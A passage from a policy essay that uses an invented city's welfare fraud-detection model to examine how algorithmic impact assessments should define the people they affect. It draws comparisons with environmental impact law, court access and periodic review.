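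This method needs a list of all the city's systems, which few cities have. Christofi cites research that counted 321 smart city initiatives in Amsterdam, with no central strategy. The boundary problem also applies here, because a study that covers a large area or a long period can make any single effect look insignificant.

### Fitting the list to the findings

In the Brownsville case, the court expected the agency to set the boundary of who is affected to match its own findings about effects. By the same reasoning, if the invented city's assessment finds that a flag cuts household income for six weeks, it has to count households. The list of 33,000 data subjects fails this test, even though it is much longer than the list of 2,700, because it leaves out people whom the city expects to lose money.

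Before launch, nobody knows which recipients the model will flag, so all 30,000 recipients and the 24,000 people who live with them face the risk. Under the rule, the city should tell all 54,000 about the risk and consult them, not only the roughly 2,700 who would feel the effects in a year. The smaller figure is still useful for describing the harm, and the city should report separately that 1,980 of the 2,700 belong to households in which the recipient did nothing wrong.

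The rule can also shorten a list. If the city looks for harm to the former recipients and finds that their files had no further consequences for them, it can leave them out and explain why. The rule has the same weakness here as it did with FERC's air models. If the city never examines household income, its assessment will contain no finding on income for the list of people to match, so somebody outside the city has to raise the issue.

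### Unequal error and the comparison population

Suppose 9,000 of the 30,000 recipients were born abroad. The model flags 600 of them, 440 wrongly. It flags 900 of the other 21,000, 660 wrongly. Before the city bought the model, caseworkers chose whom to investigate, and in a typical year they wrongly stopped payments to 720 recipients born abroad and 880 others. A fifth of all the city's residents were born abroad.

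| Comparison | Recipients born abroad | Compared with | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that were wrong | 73% (440 of 600) | 73% of flags on other recipients (660 of 900) | No difference |
| Share of recipients wrongly flagged | 4.9% (440 of 9,000) | 3.1% of other recipients (660 of 21,000) | 1.6 times as high |
| Share of all wrong flags | 40% (440 of 1,100) | 20% of city residents | Twice as high |
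| Share wrongly flagged, before and after | 4.9% with the model | 8.0% with caseworkers alone (720 of 9,000) | Fell by 39% |

All four results are arithmetically correct. The vendor could truthfully report that its flags are equally reliable for both groups, while a migrants' association could truthfully report that its members are 1.6 times as likely to lose their payments by mistake. For a recipient who has done nothing wrong, the association's figure matters more. The comparison with all residents is the weakest for judging the model, because it reflects who needs benefits as well as the model's errors.

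Hyperdimensional's *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, an essay that opposes requiring such assessments, makes a strong case for the comparison with caseworkers. It argues that nobody can tell whether an algorithm is an improvement without knowing how people made the same decisions. That is right, and a city that omitted this comparison would leave out the best argument for its model. But a city that used only this comparison would repeat the weakness of the one at Logan airport, which treated the existing inequality as the baseline. Caseworkers were 1.9 times as likely to make this mistake with recipients born abroad as with others. The assessment should report both that the model narrows this gap and that it does not close it.

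### AI has no geography

An assessor usually can't start from a map to identify the people an AI system affects, and those who share a risk from a fraud-detection model may never meet. Mantelero pointed out in an earlier article, *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), that AI systems can also keep changing how they classify people, which makes it harder to say who could represent those people.

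Distance was only a rough substitute for exposure. Courts rejected distance-based boundaries that didn't fit the facts, and the Tiwi Islanders won their case even though they were 138 kilometres away. For a benefits model, payment records are a better starting point than any distance-based boundary because they contain the name and address of everyone the model scores. The city can then reach household members through the recipients.

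The reply fails for groups that the model itself creates. Suppose 300 of the 1,100 wrongly flagged people had moved house twice in a year and paid their rent in cash. They have no association, and none of them knows that this combination raised their score, so they cannot organise as Forest Grove's residents did, who already knew each other. The city would have to look for such patterns itself, in test results before launch and in its wrong flags afterwards. Records are also little help with a general-purpose chatbot, which may affect people through what somebody else does with its answers.

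### No court reviews the assessment

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) argue in *A relationship and not a thing* that access to the courts is a large part of what makes environmental assessment work. In the United States, opponents of a project sue the agency that accepted the study, which is easier than suing the company behind the project. They can argue that the study ignored an impact, measured it badly or led the agency to choose a worse alternative. The possibility of a lawsuit sets a minimum standard of care even if few decisions end up in court. Without that possibility, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues expect a regulator that deals only with developers to drift towards the developers' view of what counts as harm.

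They also explain why people harmed by algorithms have trouble getting into US federal courts. *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) requires an injury that is concrete, particular to the plaintiff, and actual or imminent. Later rulings held that fear of harm and "bare procedural violations" are not enough. If the invented city were American, the 1,100 people wrongly flagged could show that they had lost income. The 28,500 people the model scored but did not flag probably couldn't sue over a bad assessment until they were harmed.

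Getting evidence is another obstacle. When Black video creators sued YouTube over its content filters, they cited a researcher's criticism of biased filtering tools at Google, which owns YouTube. The court rejected this because it couldn't know whether YouTube used the same tools. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies also have a reason not to study their own systems, since they can be liable for dangers they knew about.

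One proposal is for lawmakers to give the public rights over the assessment itself. The European Law Institute has drafted such rights, based on the Aarhus Convention. Members of the public concerned and recognised organisations could complain to a supervisory authority that a system lacked a proper assessment. The authority would normally have to decide within three months, and the complainant could then go to court. People could also challenge an individual decision because the system behind it had not been properly assessed. A recipient whose payments stopped could therefore argue that the city had never studied the effect on households.

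This would probably work in Europe if a legislature adopted it, but Article 27 contains nothing like it. A deployer only has to notify the regulator and doesn't need its approval, so there isn't even a decision accepting the study that someone could challenge. In the United States, the same rulings are an obstacle to the proposal, because a breach of a new procedural right might itself be a "bare" violation. Judges may also refuse to consider hypothetical future uses, as the court did in a British appeal over police facial recognition that Christofi describes.

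As under NEPA, even a successful challenge would lead only to a better study, because the supervisory authority in the European Law Institute's rules couldn't object to a properly assessed system, whatever the assessment showed. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 article by the legal scholar Katyal, proposes something stronger, a "human impact statement" that draws partly on California's environmental law and commits organisations to accountability and non-discrimination in substance as well as procedure. In the invented city, such a duty might mean continuing to pay people during an investigation. That would help the 2,700 more than any improvement to the list, but judges would have to decide how much harm is acceptable.

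### The system changes after approval

A vendor can update a model overnight, so the assessment may describe a system that no longer exists. Part of the problem is foreseeing harm. Christian Sandvig, who studies algorithms, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some of their harms are foreseeable and others are not, and that he feared the unforeseeable group was "quite large", according to the record on openparliament.ca. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) uses environmental impact statements as a model for documenting AI but notes that their incremental procedure led policymakers to evaluate effects piecemeal.

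One reply is to use the wider list, based on interests, which takes longer to write but needs fewer corrections when the model is updated. If a new version flagged 2,500 people a year instead of 1,500, the count by causal link would rise from 2,700 to 4,500. The count by interests would stay at 57,090 because it already includes everyone a new version could flag.

The other reply is regular review. The European Law Institute proposes that the authority check a system after six months, then every two years, and whenever there are signs of serious harm that the report did not foresee. The experts who first examined a high-risk system would see the amended report. The city could also switch off a harmful model within a day, which is not possible with a motorway.

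But those reviews would not require another public consultation. The institute thinks a new consultation would be excessive for what might be minor changes. It is right about minor changes, but its rule makes no exception for major ones. If an update doubled the number of wrong flags just after a review and the city didn't notice, 2,200 more people could lose their payments by mistake before the next review. Recipients would be the most likely to notice, but nobody would have to ask them. US law handles this better on paper, since it would require a supplement and a new comment period, as at Brownsville. A similar duty for AI could apply when an update changes which groups the model wrongly flags, and not just how many people.

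### Wide lists are unworkable

*On Algorithmic Impact Assessments* makes the broadest case against borrowing from environmental law. The Hyperdimensional essay argues that environmental assessment presumes projects are harmful until shown otherwise and has made it harder to build in America, and that algorithmic assessments would do the same to software. In its example, a business that uses a language model for customer enquiries, quotes and invoices might need a separate assessment for each. The essay also argues that most businesses are ill-equipped to judge how a model's biases would affect such different uses.

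These are good reasons not to require a long study of every invoice. They are weaker for a city that can stop people's income, and a long list of affected people doesn't necessarily make the study long. The 57,090 people in the invented case fall into a few categories, and the city doesn't have to interview each of them. The Australian judges accepted a properly announced meeting as a way to consult a clan. The European Law Institute limits public consultation to high-risk systems to avoid excessive burdens. The consultation must last at least 30 days and include an online form, while a hearing is optional. The authority must also make sure that those specifically affected can take part.

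At one euro a letter, writing to all the recipients would cost €30,000, and the letter could ask them to show it to the people they live with. The city could consult the caseworkers in one meeting. If each wrong flag takes four hours to clear up, caseworkers spend 4,400 hours a year on mistakes that early comments might have helped the city avoid.

The reply fails when the list includes people in other cities. The invented city has no addresses for the 110,000 people there and no power over how their officials use the model. It could at least share its findings with those officials, but lowering a system's risk score because another authority has assessed it works against affected people. In the European Law Institute's sample questions for its screening test, an authority takes ten points off its risk score if another authority has already assessed the same system, and one point if it has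 consulted the affected communities about its definition of fairness. The values are only examples, but they rest on the idea that wide use makes a system less risky. Wide use can also mean that one mistake affects more people, as the institute recognises when it discusses systemic impacts.

A wide list of affected people also risks becoming a formality. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI systems, notes that the effectiveness of impact assessments depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out. An organisation could satisfy most of the rules in force by sending a letter to 30,000 people, even if the letter led to no change in the plan.

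The list still needs a limit, and a reasonable one is Justice Lee's test from the Tiwi case, which requires people to have an interest beyond that of the general public. It would exclude taxpayers who merely want less fraud. It would include people who stop claiming the benefit because they fear a false accusation, but none of the five counts includes them, and letters to current recipients won't reach them. Advice centres and food banks are more likely to know who they are.
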